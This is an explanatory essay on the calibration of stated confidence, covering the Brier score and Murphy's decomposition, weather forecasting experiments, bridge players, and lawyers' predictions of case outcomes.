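# Calibration of Stated Confidence Across Professions

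## What calibration means and how it is measured

Calibration is how closely people's stated confidence matches how often they are right. A weather forecaster who gives a 90% chance of rain on a hundred days is well calibrated if it rains on about ninety of them. A physician who claims to be 90% sure of each of a hundred diagnoses but gets only seventy right is poorly calibrated, even if the claim was sincere.

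Those figures are invented, but the contrast has a basis in research. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reviewed existing research and found that weather forecasters were quite well calibrated, while most other people were poorly calibrated, usually because they were too confident. *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 2009) reports that physicians at an outpatient clinic overestimated their patients' probability of pneumonia. *Stay calibrated* (2025), a guide for decision-makers from the Behavioural Insights Team, lists weather forecasters among the rare well-calibrated groups, along with bridge players and "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). It describes overconfidence as rampant in fields from surgery to business strategy.

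The difference matters to anyone who has to act on expert verdicts without being able to check them. This includes patients choosing a treatment, clients deciding whether to settle a lawsuit, and developers of AI systems, who train and test their systems on labels, meaning experts' verdicts on items such as scans or written answers. The expert's stated confidence is often the only clue to which verdicts deserve trust. Someone who accepts fifty verdicts at "90% sure" expects about five mistakes. If the expert is right only 70% of the time at that level, there will be about fifteen.

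Stated confidence is the probability or scale rating that a person gives to their answer being right or to an event happening, which may differ from how confident they privately feel. It takes a long record of outcomes, rather than a single one, to show that a stated probability is wrong, because events with a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* gives the standard definition, which is that 30% of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster assigns a 30% probability occur in the long run. It also proves that people whose probabilities are mutually consistent will always expect to be well calibrated. Their belief that they are well calibrated is therefore poor evidence that they are, and their probabilities have to be checked against outcomes.

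### The calibration curve and the size of the gap

Researchers usually show calibration with a calibration curve. As Lichtenstein and colleagues describe the method, a researcher collects many judgments whose right answers are known or soon will be, and sorts them into bands of stated confidence, such as 60% to 69%. The researcher then plots the share of correct judgments in each band against the band's average confidence. For a perfectly calibrated person, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

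For example, an expert might give verdicts on 100 cases. The expert states 90% confidence on 50 of them and is right on 35 (70%), and states 60% confidence on the other 50 and is right on 30 (60%). The curve has two points. The point at 60% confidence is on the diagonal, and the point at 90% is well below it.

The simplest summary is overconfidence, which is mean stated confidence minus the share of judgments that prove right. The expert's mean confidence is 75% and accuracy is 65%, so overconfidence is 10 percentage points. This number gives the direction of the error, but errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a second expert says 90% and 60% equally often, and is right 80% of the time when saying 90% and 70% of the time when saying 60%. That expert's overconfidence is zero, although each stated confidence is off by 10 percentage points.

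Expected calibration error avoids the cancelling. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands, ignoring sign, with each band weighted by the number of judgments in it. For the first expert half the judgments have a gap of 0.20 and half have none:

0.5 × |0.90 − 0.70| + 0.5 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.10

The second expert also scores 0.10. The measure's name comes from machine learning, but the formula is older. Lichtenstein and colleagues list it as the "mean absolute discrepancy score" that the psychologists Adams and Adams used in 1961.

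The result depends on how the researcher draws the bands. If all of the second expert's answers go into one band, the expected calibration error falls to zero. Chance also pushes the measure upward in small samples, because every random departure from the diagonal counts as a gap and none can offset another. A perfectly calibrated person who says 90% ten times will get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time, so a record of seven out of ten is weak evidence of poor calibration. Thirty-five out of fifty is much stronger evidence, because a calibrated person would get that few right less than 0.01% of the time.

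Researchers often get large samples by pooling many people's answers, but a pooled curve can hide differences between individuals. Calibration is a property of the individual, as Lichtenstein and colleagues point out. The combined answers of an overconfident surgeon and an underconfident one, for example, could produce a curve close to the diagonal. A finding that a profession is well calibrated therefore doesn't establish that its individual members are.

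### The Brier score, and why honesty pays

Neither measure so far gives a person credit for knowing more. The Brier score does. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the answer was right or the event happened and as 0 otherwise. Lower is better. Each right answer at 90% costs the expert (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one costs 0.81. At 60% the costs are 0.16 and 0.36. The total is

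35 × 0.01 + 15 × 0.81 + 30 × 0.16 + 20 × 0.36 = 24.5

and dividing by 100 cases gives 0.245. For comparison, anyone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 whatever happens. The expert has done barely better than that, mostly because of the fifteen confident mistakes, which account for about half the total.

In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Glenn Brier (1950) set out to solve a practical problem at the United States Weather Bureau, where he worked. He wanted a grade that gave forecasters no reason to "play the system", which they could do if they knew how their office would grade them, by issuing whatever forecast would get a good grade instead of the one they believed. His original formula adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome, rain and no rain alike, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives double the figures used here. On that scale the expert's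 score would be 0.49. Published Brier scores use both versions, and it is easy to compare them by mistake without checking which one was used.

The score has the property Brier wanted, and the proof takes two lines. Suppose an expert believes an answer has probability p of being right, and states the probability r. By the expert's own lights the penalty will be (1 − r)² with probability p and r² with probability 1 − p. The expected penalty is

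p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The expert cannot change the first part when answering. The second part is zero when r equals p and positive otherwise, so the expert does best by stating exactly what they believe. An expert who believes 70% and says so expects a penalty of 0.21. Saying 90% raises the expected penalty to 0.25, and claiming certainty raises it to 0.30.

A scoring rule is proper if people get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. Many reasonable-looking rules are not proper. If the Brier score used the absolute difference between probability and outcome instead of the squared difference, an expert who believes 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, so anyone who understood the rule would learn to exaggerate. The logarithmic score, which is also proper and common, bases the penalty on the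 logarithm of the probability a person gave to what actually happened. It penalizes confident errors more heavily than the Brier score does, and a person who says 100% and is wrong receives an infinite penalty.

All of this assumes that a person wants only a good score. Brier noted that forecasters at first criticised his method, partly, he thought, because they were disillusioned to find how seldom they could forecast rain with much certainty. People whose income depends on sounding sure also have a financial reason not to admit uncertainty, and usually nobody scores their predictions.

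### Calibration and discrimination

A colleague who is also right on 65 of the same 100 cases, but says 65% every time, would have a calibration curve with a single point, on the diagonal. The colleague's overconfidence and expected calibration error would both be zero, and the Brier score would be 0.2275, better than the expert's 0.245. But the colleague's confidence wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to believe, because it never varies.

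The missing quality is discrimination, or how well confidence separates right judgments from wrong ones, whatever its average level. The expert has a little of it. An employer with time to double-check half of the expert's cases could pick the ones marked 60% and catch 20 of the 35 mistakes. With the colleague's cases, the employer would have to choose half at random and would catch about 17 or 18.

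Allan Murphy, an American pioneer of forecast verification, showed in 1973 how to split the Brier score so that the two qualities appear separately. Group together all the judgments that received the same stated probability. Let c be the overall share that proved right, c_t the share that proved right in group t, r_t the probability stated for that group, n_t the number of judgments in it and N the total. Then

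Brier score = c(1 − c) − (1/N) Σ n_t (c_t − c)² + (1/N) Σ n_t (r_t − c_t)²

The term c(1 − c) is the uncertainty in the set of outcomes, and for the expert it is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. The second term measures discrimination, and it lowers the score. The expert was right 70% of the time in one group and 60% in the other, each 5 points from the overall 65%, so the term is 0.05² = 0.0025. The last term is miscalibration. Stated confidence was off by 0.20 in half the cases and exact in the rest, which gives 0.5 × 0.20² = 0.02. The expert's score is therefore 0.2275 − 0.0025 + 0.02 = 0.245.

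For a rain forecaster, the uncertainty term depends only on how often it rained, which the forecaster does not control. When people rate their confidence in answers they chose themselves, c is their own accuracy. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that in a two-choice test the term could be called "knowledge". It shrinks as a person's accuracy rises from chance towards 100%. A good Brier score can therefore come from knowing the subject well, from distinguishing one's right answers from one's wrong ones, or from choosing numbers that match one's record, and the total alone does not distinguish these.

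The expert's losses come from the miscalibration term, which is also the easiest to repair. Someone who has seen the record can read the expert's future "90%" judgments as 70% and leave the "60%" judgments unchanged. This method, called recalibration, replaces a stated confidence with the accuracy of past judgments at that level. If the pattern holds, recalibration removes this loss and the expert scores better than the colleague.

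| | Expert | Expert, recalibrated | Colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated | 90% or 60% | 70% or 60% | always 65% |
| Accuracy | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Overconfidence | 10 points | 0 | 0 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertainty | 0.2275 | 0.2275 | 0.2275 |
| Discrimination (subtracted) | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0 |
| Miscalibration (added) | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.245 | 0.225 | 0.2275 |

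*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* sets out a simpler way to read Murphy's terms, which can be applied to the table. Miscalibration is the score a person got minus the score they would have got after recalibration (0.245 − 0.225). Discrimination is the score for stating the overall average every time minus the recalibrated score (0.2275 − 0.225).

No comparable repair exists for the colleague. Zhu and Ebert, who specialize in verifying weather forecasts, make the general point that statistical correction can fix calibration but cannot improve discrimination. A correction can change what "65%" means, but if the colleague gives every case the same number, it cannot separate the more likely cases from the less likely ones. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) observes that reliable (well-calibrated) forecasts are not hard to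 produce if they don't have to be informative. The colleague needed to know their own average accuracy, which is more than many people know, but needed no insight into any particular case.

Real forecasts can have the expert's problem in a much more extreme form. Wilks (2000), in *Diagnostic Verification of the Climate Prediction Center Long-Lead Outlooks, 1995–98*, examined American government outlooks that gave the chances, up to a year ahead, that a season's temperature or rainfall would be unusually low, average or unusually high. The forecasters used the climate of 1961–90 as their baseline, but the years they were forecasting turned out warmer and wetter. As a result, their probabilities were badly off, and an overall score related to Brier's showed very little skill. Yet warm seasons did come more often when the forecasters gave them a higher chance than usual. The temperature outlooks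 were informative in this way at every range, and the rainfall outlooks were up to a few months ahead. Wilks thought the overall score made the outlooks look less useful than they were. Recalibrating from those years would have helped later users only if the climate kept departing from the baseline by a similar amount.

The vocabulary varies between fields. Meteorologists usually call calibration "reliability", and they tend to call the discrimination term in Murphy's formula "resolution". The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, an international group of weather scientists, reserves "discrimination" for a closely related question that starts from the outcome instead of the forecast, which is whether forecasts of an outcome are more frequent when that outcome occurs. Medical researchers commonly measure this with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve.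 For confidence in answers, this is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means confidence does not help tell right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. The expert's value is about 0.55 and the colleague's is exactly 0.5. *Receiver operating characteristic analysis of diagnostic skill*, a study of 56 pediatricians, reports this kind of measure separately from calibration, which is necessary to distinguish a physician who uses the wrong numbers from one who cannot tell the sick from the well.

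### Events, answers and intervals

People state confidence about different kinds of thing, and the word "overconfident" shifts its meaning with them.

A physician can overestimate the probability of a disease and still be underconfident in their own verdicts. Suppose a physician gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of pneumonia, and ten of them have it. The physician has overestimated pneumonia. But a 30% chance of pneumonia is a 70% chance of no pneumonia, so if the physician's working verdict was "no pneumonia", they were 70% confident in a verdict that was right 90% of the time. A report that physicians overestimate a disease therefore does not by itself show that they trust their own judgment too much, and some of the medical literature is easy to misread on this point.

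To measure confidence in a person's own answer, researchers instead ask the person to choose an answer and then say how likely it is to be right. *The Effects of Gender and Instructions* opens with a typical question from this research, whether the Suez Canal or the Panama Canal is longer. With two options, confidence should range from 50% (a pure guess) to 100%, because anyone who thinks their answer is less than 50% likely to be right should switch to the other one. With four options, the minimum is 25%. Most of the laboratory evidence for overconfidence comes from questions like these. This format is also the closest to the task of an expert labelling data, who picks a verdict and then says how sure they are.

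The remaining kind is an interval for a quantity. An engineer might say there is a 1% chance that a repair will take less than two hours and a 1% chance that it will take more than twelve. If the engineer is well calibrated, the true value should fall outside such limits 2% of the time over many estimates. In the studies that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed, it fell outside between 20% and 50% of the time, which they called a nearly universal bias towards intervals that are too narrow. People look more overconfident on this measure than on any other in their review. But the difference between the formats is partly a matter of wording. They note that a researcher can turn a question about the population of Brazil into one about whether it exceeds 85 million. A profession tested on intervals may therefore look worse calibrated than one tested on yes-or-no events simply because of the question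 format.

### Three explanations for the professional differences

Researchers have offered three main explanations of why stated confidence matches the record better in some professions than in others. The first is feedback, since weather forecasters learn within a day whether it rained, while many other experts learn late, or never, whether they were right. The second is professional role, since clients and colleagues may reward people for sounding sure. *Insightful or Wishful* (Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues, 2010) found that 481 American lawyers were on the whole overconfident about reaching their own goals in cases set for trial, which would fit this explanation. The third is that much of the apparent difference arises because researchers gave some professions harder questions than others, or asked them in a form that makes overconfidence more likely to appear.

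## The case that quick, regular feedback produces calibrated experts

According to the feedback explanation, calibration is a skill that people learn by judging many similar events, putting a number on each judgment and soon finding out what happened. On this view, weather forecasters are well calibrated because they see their mistakes often enough to notice a pattern, not because they have a special gift for judging uncertainty.

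A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain builds up a record that anyone can check, whereas one who calls rain "likely" can defend the word whether or not it rains. The record has to be long, because chance can hide a consistent error in a short one. An expert who makes one 70% forecast a week needs about two years to collect a hundred outcomes, and longer if they never learn how some of the forecasts turned out.

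Quick feedback helps because a forecaster who gave a 70% chance of rain and learns the next morning that it stayed dry can still remember the reasons for that forecast and ask which of them was wrong. The correction is useful only if the next case resembles the last one.

### How Americans came to get rain forecasts in percentages

American rain forecasting meets all of these conditions. *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (Winkler and Murphy, 1975) dates the practice from 1955, when the Travelers Weather Service in Hartford, Connecticut, began issuing probabilities of rain. Government forecasters followed in Los Angeles in 1956 and San Francisco in 1957. In 1965 the National Weather Service, then called the Weather Bureau, extended the practice nationwide. According to *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology* (Murphy and Winkler, 1973), some forecasters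 and some of the public resisted at first, but by the early 1970s the evidence suggested that both groups considered the percentages an important part of the forecast.

A 30% chance of rain officially means a 30% chance that at least a hundredth of an inch will fall at a given point in the forecast area during the forecast period. The forecast office normally checks this at a single official rain gauge, so the outcome of every forecast is clear within a day or two and leaves no room for argument. Forecasters also make these judgments very often. In a four-and-a-half-month experiment in St. Louis, the busiest forecaster made 159 sets of rain forecasts.

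### The experiments of 1972 and 1973

That experiment was one of three that Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler, of Indiana University's business school, ran in four Weather Service offices from August 1972 to March 1973. They wanted to test how well working forecasters could put probabilities on the weather, including questions they didn't routinely answer.

Winkler and Murphy checked 771 sets of forecasts, made by 14 forecasters for the St. Louis metropolitan area, against 20 rain gauges. Each set included the forecasters' usual estimate, the chance of rain at an average point in the area, along with the chance of rain at one or more of the gauges, which they did not normally forecast. For the average point, their mean probability was within 0.2 percentage points of the frequency of rain. A close average can hide errors in opposite directions, but the calibration curve also departed only slightly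 from the diagonal, with low probabilities a little too high and high ones a little too low. The evidence is thinner than 771 sets would suggest, because the forecasts covered only 265 twelve-hour periods, most of which the office forecast three times.

The same people did much worse on the unfamiliar question. On average, they gave a 24% chance of rain somewhere in the area, but it rained there 33% of the time. In about 89% of the sets, they gave the whole area the same chance of rain as the most likely single point. In another 8%, they gave the area a lower chance than that point, which can't be right because rain at any one gauge is rain in the area.

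This comparison is the best evidence in the three experiments for the feedback explanation. The same people forecast the same weather at the same hour, and the only difference was whether their job had given them practice and feedback on that question. Some forecasters may have misunderstood the question. In a survey of almost 700 Weather Service forecasters, only 40% preferred the official definition of a rain probability, while 36% preferred the chance of rain anywhere in the area. But the researchers had printed the definitions on every response sheet, and regular feedback would probably have exposed a misunderstanding. Winkler and Murphy themselves suggested that feedback and experience might teach forecasters to avoid the error, but they did not test this.

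In the Denver experiment, described in *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting* (Murphy and Winkler, 1974), four forecasters gave temperature ranges. They had on average 26 years of experience in weather forecasting and nearly six years in forecasting with probabilities. Their public temperature forecasts carried no probabilities, so this task was also new to them, although they had been seeing the size of their temperature errors for decades.

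Two of the four forecasters built their ranges in steps. For each day's high or low, the forecaster first named a temperature that the true value was equally likely to fall above or below. The forecaster then split the range below that temperature into two equally likely parts, split the lower part again, and did the same in reverse on the upper side. The range between the two inner splits should contain the true temperature 50% of the time, and the range between the two outer splits 75% of the time. In 132 forecasts, the narrower range contained it 60 times (45%) and the wider one 97 times (73%), differences that could easily be due to chance.

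The other two forecasters stated the probability that the temperature would fall within a fixed range, 5°F or 9°F wide, around their own central estimate. They were overconfident by about 14 percentage points for both widths.

| Office and question | Forecasts | Mean stated probability | How often it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| St. Louis, rain at an average point | 771 | 23% | 23% |
| St. Louis, rain anywhere in the area | 771 | 24% | 33% |
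| Denver, range built to hold 50% | 132 | 50% | 45% |
| Denver, range built to hold 75% | 132 | 75% | 73% |
| Denver, fixed range of 5°F | 122 | 60% | 46% |
| Denver, fixed range of 9°F | 122 | 80% | 66% |

Feedback doesn't explain the difference between the two Denver methods, because all four forecasters worked in the same office and saw the same thermometer readings. The difference may come from the form of the question or from the forecasters themselves, since nobody used both methods. One of the two forecasters who used fixed ranges also set his central estimates 1.5°F too low on average, which made his ranges too low as well. Still, Murphy and Winkler point out that even the worse pair did better than participants in many laboratory studies of ranges. They credit the forecasters' knowledge of weather, since most people in those studies were not experts in the subjects they were judging.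 These experiments do not separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of feedback.

*Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) became the standard reference on the subject. Its calibration curve for routine rain forecasts runs close to the diagonal.

### A check on nearly 13 million forecasts

In *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011) compared published probabilities of precipitation with what fell at 734 weather stations across the mainland United States. They collected the forecasts that the National Weather Service, The Weather Channel and a company called CustomWeather posted on their websites each day from November 2008 to October 2010. Of the 12.8 million forecasts, 1.4 million were Weather Service forecasts for one to three days ahead. Such records show forecasters'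 routine work, whereas experiments with a handful of volunteers might make a profession look better calibrated than it is.

The table gives the Weather Service's results for the cool season (October to March) and the warm season. The last column is a skill score, which compares the forecasts' Brier score with the score from stating the overall frequency of rain every time. A skill score of 0 means the forecasts did no better than that baseline, and 1 means they were perfect.

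| Season and days ahead | Mean stated probability | How often it rained | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool, 1 day | 20.1% | 21.8% | 0.47 |
| Cool, 2 days | 18.8% | 21.9% | 0.41 |
| Cool, 3 days | 16.8% | 21.8% | 0.33 |
| Warm, 1 day | 18.9% | 22.0% | 0.36 |
| Warm, 2 days | 17.5% | 21.9% | 0.30 |
| Warm, 3 days | 15.8% | 21.9% | 0.22 |

The forecasts helped separate wet days from dry ones, and this benefit was roughly ten times the loss from miscalibration. But they understated the chance of rain by between 2 and 6 percentage points in both seasons and at every range, and the bias was larger at longer ranges.

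Part of the bias probably comes from how the website displayed forecasts. The Weather Service did not display a probability of 0% and seldom displayed one of 10%, so Bickel and colleagues counted every blank as 0%, as they thought most users would. Some of those blanks must have meant 10%. These hidden 10% forecasts could conceivably explain all of the one-day bias in the cool season, which would require about one forecast in six to be a hidden 10%. They are much less likely to explain the three-day bias, because they would have to make up at least half of all forecasts.

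Bickel and colleagues conclude that most of the Weather Service's probabilities were "not well calibrated", but their test was very strict. A stated probability passed only if the frequency of rain fell within the range that chance would produce 99% of the time for perfectly calibrated forecasts. That range narrows as the number of forecasts grows, and for 10,000 forecasts of 50% it runs from 48.7% to 51.3%. The calculation also treats every forecast as independent, though one storm can decide the outcome at dozens of stations, and the researchers acknowledge that allowing for this would widen the range. Among the one-day forecasts for the warm season, 10% and 90% passed the test and 20% and 30% came very close. The researchers estimate that adding 5 points to the probabilities between 40% and 80% would improve them. Rounding to the nearest ten explains some of that error, and the rest is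 a tendency to understate the chance of rain.

These errors are small compared with the two Denver forecasters' 14-point gap, and smaller still compared with the worst laboratory results. But they are a problem for the strongest version of the feedback explanation, which holds that quick feedback is enough to correct any steady error. If that were true, the Weather Service's forecasters should have noticed that rain came more often than they said, because by 2008 the service had been issuing rain probabilities nationwide for more than forty years. Either they did not keep track of their averages, or feedback removes large errors and leaves small ones.

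### How much of the credit belongs to the models

Even if all these figures are right, the forecasters may not have learned calibration for themselves. Since the early 1970s the Weather Service has given its forecasters computer-generated rain probabilities, and a forecaster who merely copied a well-calibrated probability would look well calibrated too. The first system of this kind, PEATMOS, took the output of a physical model of the atmosphere and looked up what had happened in the past when the model gave the same output, for instance how often rain had followed a prediction of 80% relative humidity. This is close to recalibration, but it uses the computer's record instead of a person's.

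Murphy and Winkler designed their third experiment to measure how much the PEATMOS guidance influenced forecasts. From December 1972 to March 1973, nine forecasters in Great Falls, Montana, and six in Seattle forecast rain for a total of seven towns and cities. On each shift, they studied everything available except the PEATMOS figures and wrote down their probabilities. Then they looked at the PEATMOS figures and wrote down their final probabilities.

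The forecasters plainly did not copy the PEATMOS computer guidance, which had little effect on their forecasts. In Seattle, their mean probability went from 34.9% to 35.1% after they saw the computer's figures, which averaged 42.8%. Their Brier scores hardly changed in either office. PEATMOS scored slightly better than the forecasters in Great Falls, where seeing it seems to have helped them a little, and slightly worse in Seattle, where it seems to have done a little harm.

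That does not show that the forecasters could have managed without computers. They had already formed an opinion when they saw PEATMOS, and people tend to stick to a number they have just written down. Murphy and Winkler warned that showing the guidance last would probably make its influence look smaller than it was in ordinary work. The forecasters may also have learned from earlier PEATMOS figures which probabilities were sensible. The calibration curves from this experiment looked rather poor for both the forecasters and the computer, although many of the points rested on few forecasts.

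Older records suggest that forecasters had made progress on their own. Winkler and Murphy mention a 1965 Weather Bureau study by Lawrence Hughes, from before PEATMOS existed, in which rain probabilities were too high at the bottom of the scale and too low at the top, as in St. Louis.

From 2008 to 2010, human forecasters at The Weather Channel worked on the forecasts for the first six days and rarely touched the later ones. The company also distorted some of its probabilities to suit its audience. In the cool season, its skill score fell gradually from 0.42 one day ahead to 0.12 six days ahead, then to 0.06 at seven days and below zero at eight and nine. Bickel and colleagues take this as a sign that the human forecasters added considerable skill.

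Any forecast becomes less informative the further ahead it looks, but that alone cannot push the skill score below zero, because anyone can score zero by stating the usual frequency of rain. A negative score means that miscalibration lowered the score by more than the forecasts' information raised it, so the computer's probabilities at that range were badly calibrated. The comparison does not show how good the computer's probabilities were in the first six days, when people were correcting them. They may have needed much less correction.

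CustomWeather's results also count against the idea that access to models guarantees calibration. In the warm season, its one-day forecasts gave rain an average chance of 26%, but rain fell 32% of the time. This was the largest bias among the three providers at any forecast range. The difficulty of the task doesn't explain the bias, though CustomWeather's forecasts covered 24 hours instead of 12, which made rain more frequent and harder to forecast.

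Forecasters have come to rely even more on computers since then. Weather Service offices now usually start from the National Blend of Models, a statistical combination of many computer forecasts, and the forecaster decides whether to change it. An official rain probability can therefore be well calibrated with little human judgment. The forecasts that the Montana and Seattle offices wrote down before seeing PEATMOS are better evidence about human calibration than millions of recent ones.

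### Bridge players, who have no computer to consult

Bridge is a cleaner test because players have to judge the odds themselves. Two pairs compete, and each deal begins with an auction in which one pair commits to a contract, the number of rounds (called tricks) it must win. One member of that pair, the declarer, then plays both partners' cards and tries to fulfil the contract while the other pair tries to stop them. Everyone learns the result within minutes, and a keen player plays thousands of deals.

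In *Facing Uncertainty in the Game of Bridge* (1987), the psychologist Gideon Keren asked tournament players to state, after the auction and before play, the probability that the declarer would make the contract. The expert players were almost perfectly calibrated, and the amateurs were overconfident.

Krawczyk and Wilamowski (2022), in *Calibration and incentives*, repeated the design with 190 amateurs at four tournaments in Warsaw and collected 2,318 predictions. The predictions contained some information but were poorly calibrated at both ends of the scale. Declarers made about 40% of the contracts that players had called impossible or very unlikely, and only about 75% of those called certain or almost certain.

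The errors in the Warsaw study do not seem to come from showing off or wishful thinking. Players wrote their predictions in secret, and defenders, who wanted the contract to fail, gave much the same probabilities as declarers, who wanted it to succeed. Lack of effort is also an unlikely cause. At two of the tournaments, the researchers offered up to 200 złoty (about 46 euros) to three randomly chosen players according to their Brier scores, and this made no difference to accuracy. However, Krawczyk and Wilamowski concede that the players may already have been trying hard without the money.

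Quick feedback looks necessary for this kind of calibration, but it is not sufficient. Keren's amateurs had also seen the result of every deal they had played within minutes, and they were still not as well calibrated as the experts. Bridge players rarely put numbers on their hunches, so they have no record to compare with the results, but this is true of experts too and does not easily explain the difference. The experts' advantage may come from having played far more deals, understanding the game better, and learning the odds of particular card distributions from books, as strong players commonly do. Some of the difference may also be selection instead of learning, since people who misjudge contracts badly are less likely to become experts.

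Keren argued that feedback improves calibration only when the items are related to each other. Bridge and weather forecasting meet this condition, but most laboratory tests do not. Someone who learns that the Suez Canal is longer than the Panama Canal is no better prepared for the next quiz question, which may be about the population of Brazil. A bridge player who fails to make a contract that looked safe, however, can use that result to judge similar contracts.

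If Keren is right, people should be well calibrated mainly on judgments like those they learned from. The St. Louis forecasters fit this prediction well, since their calibration did not carry over from forecasting rain at one point to forecasting rain anywhere in the same city. It would then be a mistake to describe a whole profession as having good or bad feedback. A surgeon who sees within hours whether a patient has bled after an operation, but seldom hears how the patient is doing ten years later, could be well calibrated about bleeding and badly calibrated about long-term results.

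## The case that professional roles reward overconfidence

According to the role explanation, lawyers may not be aiming for accuracy when they say how confident they are. On this view, an expert's stated confidence also has to attract clients and persuade opponents, and a number that does this well may bring the expert more reward than an accurate one. Lawyers find out how their cases end, so if feedback were all that mattered, a lawyer with thirty years in court should know roughly how often "90% sure" comes true.

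Suppose one lawyer tells a client that a claim has a 60% chance of winning, and another says 85%. The client can't check either number and may well hire the second lawyer. If the client then loses, that is little proof that the estimate was too high, because a claim with a true 85% chance of winning still fails about one time in seven. The higher estimate therefore brings in business with little downside, whether or not the lawyer believes it. Overcoming Bias' *Arrogant Professionals*, a short blog post, extends this argument to doctors and company executives. It suggests that more accurate professionals would inspire less confidence in their customers, but it doesn't test this.

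Once hired, an American lawyer has an ethical duty to argue zealously for the client, and it is hard to persuade a judge of something while visibly doubting it. The psychologists Loftus and Wagenaar wrote in *Lawyers' Predictions of Success* (1988, quoted by Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues) that lawyers "need to feel and display overconfidence in order to attract clients". Lawyers could still give an accurate probability in private if they only displayed overconfidence, but not if they had come to feel it.

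Some of this overconfidence may even help the client. *Optimistic Overconfidence*, a study of law students that also reviews research on lawyers, notes that negotiators who expect more can get better results. But the same optimism makes the lawyer a poor guide to whether the client should accept a settlement.

### What 481 lawyers predicted about their own cases

The largest American test of these ideas is the survey by Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues. They recruited lawyers in 44 states, mostly at professional training seminars and otherwise by telephone. Each lawyer picked a case due for trial within six to twelve months and set a minimum goal, defined as the least that would count as a win. The lawyer then estimated the probability of achieving at least that goal. After the case ended, the researchers telephoned to ask what had happened. Of the cases, 59% settled out of court, 31% went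 to trial, and the rest were dismissed or ended in some other procedural way.

No client was listening, so the lawyers had little reason to exaggerate their confidence, but they were still overconfident. Their mean confidence was 64%, and they met their goals 57% of the time. That gap is moderate, about half as large as the gap for the two Denver weather forecasters who judged fixed temperature ranges.

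The average understates the errors at both ends of the scale. The 65 lawyers who gave themselves a chance of 45% or less stated 27% on average and succeeded 48% of the time. Those who said between 46% and 65% were about right. Above that level, lawyers became more overconfident as their stated confidence rose. *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds*, a press release from Loftus's university, UC Irvine, reports that lawyers who said 86% or more succeeded only 70% of the time.

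The press release also claims that lawyers above 65% confidence met their goals less often than less confident colleagues. The paper's results contradict this, since the success rate rose from 48% in the lowest confidence band to about 70% in the highest. A lawyer's confidence was therefore useful for comparing cases, but the difference between those bands was only about 22 percentage points, whereas the lawyers' estimates implied a difference of at least 59.

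Underconfidence at the bottom of the scale is surprising if professional roles always push confidence upwards. But a role could also push confidence down. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues mention that lawyers who have had several dissatisfied clients may deliberately lower expectations. The pattern could also arise without any influence from roles, because if lawyers' estimates vary more than their real chances do, the low estimates will be too low and the high ones too high.

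The results also depended on which side the lawyer represented. The last column of the table gives the share of lawyers who said afterwards that they had met their goal.

| Side represented | Lawyers | Mean confidence | Met their goal | Said they met it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil plaintiff | 182 | 65% | 52% | 60% |
| Civil defendant | 155 | 65% | 63% | 70% |
| Prosecution | 79 | 73% | 67% | 77% |
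| Criminal defendant | 65 | 50% | 44% | 60% |
| All | 481 | 64% | 57% | 66% |

Lawyers for civil plaintiffs, the people who bring lawsuits, account for about two thirds of the total gap. A rough calculation suggests that theirs is also the only gap too large to be explained by chance. This weakens the view that advocacy itself breeds overconfidence, because lawyers for civil defendants are also advocates and were only 2 or 3 points too confident. It also isn't obvious that plaintiffs' lawyers have more to gain from exaggerating. Many work for a contingent fee, paid only if the client gets money, so they risk working unpaid when they take on a weak case.

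Failed settlement talks show a similar difference between the two sides. *Optimistic Overconfidence* cites Kiser, Asher and McShane (2008), who compared what each side had demanded or offered with the result at trial. Plaintiffs had held out for more than they won in 61% of cases, at an average cost of $43,100. Defendants had offered less than they paid in only 24%, but at an average cost of $1.14 million. These figures don't measure calibration, though, because turning down a settlement can be a reasonable gamble even if it usually fails.

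Missing results limit what the lawyer survey can show. Of the 859 lawyers who gave predictions, the researchers obtained usable results for only 481. In most of the missing cases, the trial had slipped past the end of the study. If the missing lawyers were as confident as the others, they would have had to meet their goals about 74% of the time to erase the overall gap between confidence and success. None of the four groups in the table did that well, so the missing results probably don't explain the whole gap, but they could have made it look larger or smaller.

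The lawyers also set their own goals, so a cautious lawyer could name a result that was almost certain and an ambitious one could name a result they only hoped for. In 24% of the cases the outcome was better than the goal. Opposing lawyers could also both say 65% without either being wrong, since a settlement can give each side the least it wanted. The survey therefore shows that lawyers overrate their chances of getting what they said they needed, but it can't show that they overrate their chances of winning in court.

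### Why experience did not help

Lawyers with more than ten years in practice were no better calibrated than those with ten or fewer. The experienced group stated an average confidence of 63% and succeeded 55% of the time, while the less experienced group stated 65% and succeeded 57%. Loftus and Wagenaar had already found overconfidence among criminal defence lawyers at training seminars and in a second sample, of lawyers who defended civil cases.

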